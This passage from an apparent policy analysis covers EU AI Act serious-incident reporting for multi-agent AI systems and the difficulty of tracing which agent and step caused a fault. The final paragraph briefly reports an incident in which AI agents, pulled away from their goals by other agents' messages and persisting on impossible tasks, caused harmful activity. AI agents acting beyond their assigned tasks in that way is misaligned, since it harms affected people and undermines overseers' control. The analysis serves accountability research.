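The Act does provide some ways to combine what different parties know about an incident. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority, and the employer is the one party that deals with the whole hiring round. National authorities must also pass every report to the European Commission, which could notice that reports from two countries concern the same agents. But the employer may never have heard of vendor C, and the Commission can match reports only if they share a detail.

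Guidelines can fix only part of this problem. The Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 in September 2025. It could use them to explain when one system indirectly causes harm through another, or add fields to the reporting form for the names of other agents and a shared reference number. That would help considerably, and would cost companies little if they already logged such numbers. But guidelines can't oblige vendors A and C to investigate together or share their records, because a new duty would require legislation.

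### Finding the faulty agent and step

Even an authority with all the reports and logs would have to work out which agent made the mistake. The 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues is still the main measurement of how hard this is. They gave language models the logs all at once, one step at a time, or in halves, with the model choosing which half contained the error. The models were better at naming the agent when they saw the whole log and better at finding the decisive error when they went step by step, though some methods did worse than random guessing.

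Even with the best of these methods, an investigator would blame the wrong agent almost half the time and miss the decisive step in about six cases out of seven. In the hiring case, missing the step is more serious than blaming the wrong agent, because the step determines what kind of mistake was made. If the subagent's instructions contained the error, vendor A should change how the hiring agent writes them. If the subagent misread a correct answer, vendor A needs to test the model on uncertain evidence.

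Newer models probably do better, and more complete records also help. But even if the largest reported gain from full traces, 76%, applied to finding the step, the success rate would rise only to about 25%. Such tests are also limited in what they can measure, because the human experts who labelled the logs were sometimes unsure.

The Hugging Face investigation had outside help and evidence that an applicant's complaint would never have. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, and had the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. The investigation established that two models took part and that an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents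 that drew them away from their goals, rather than to one decisive error.
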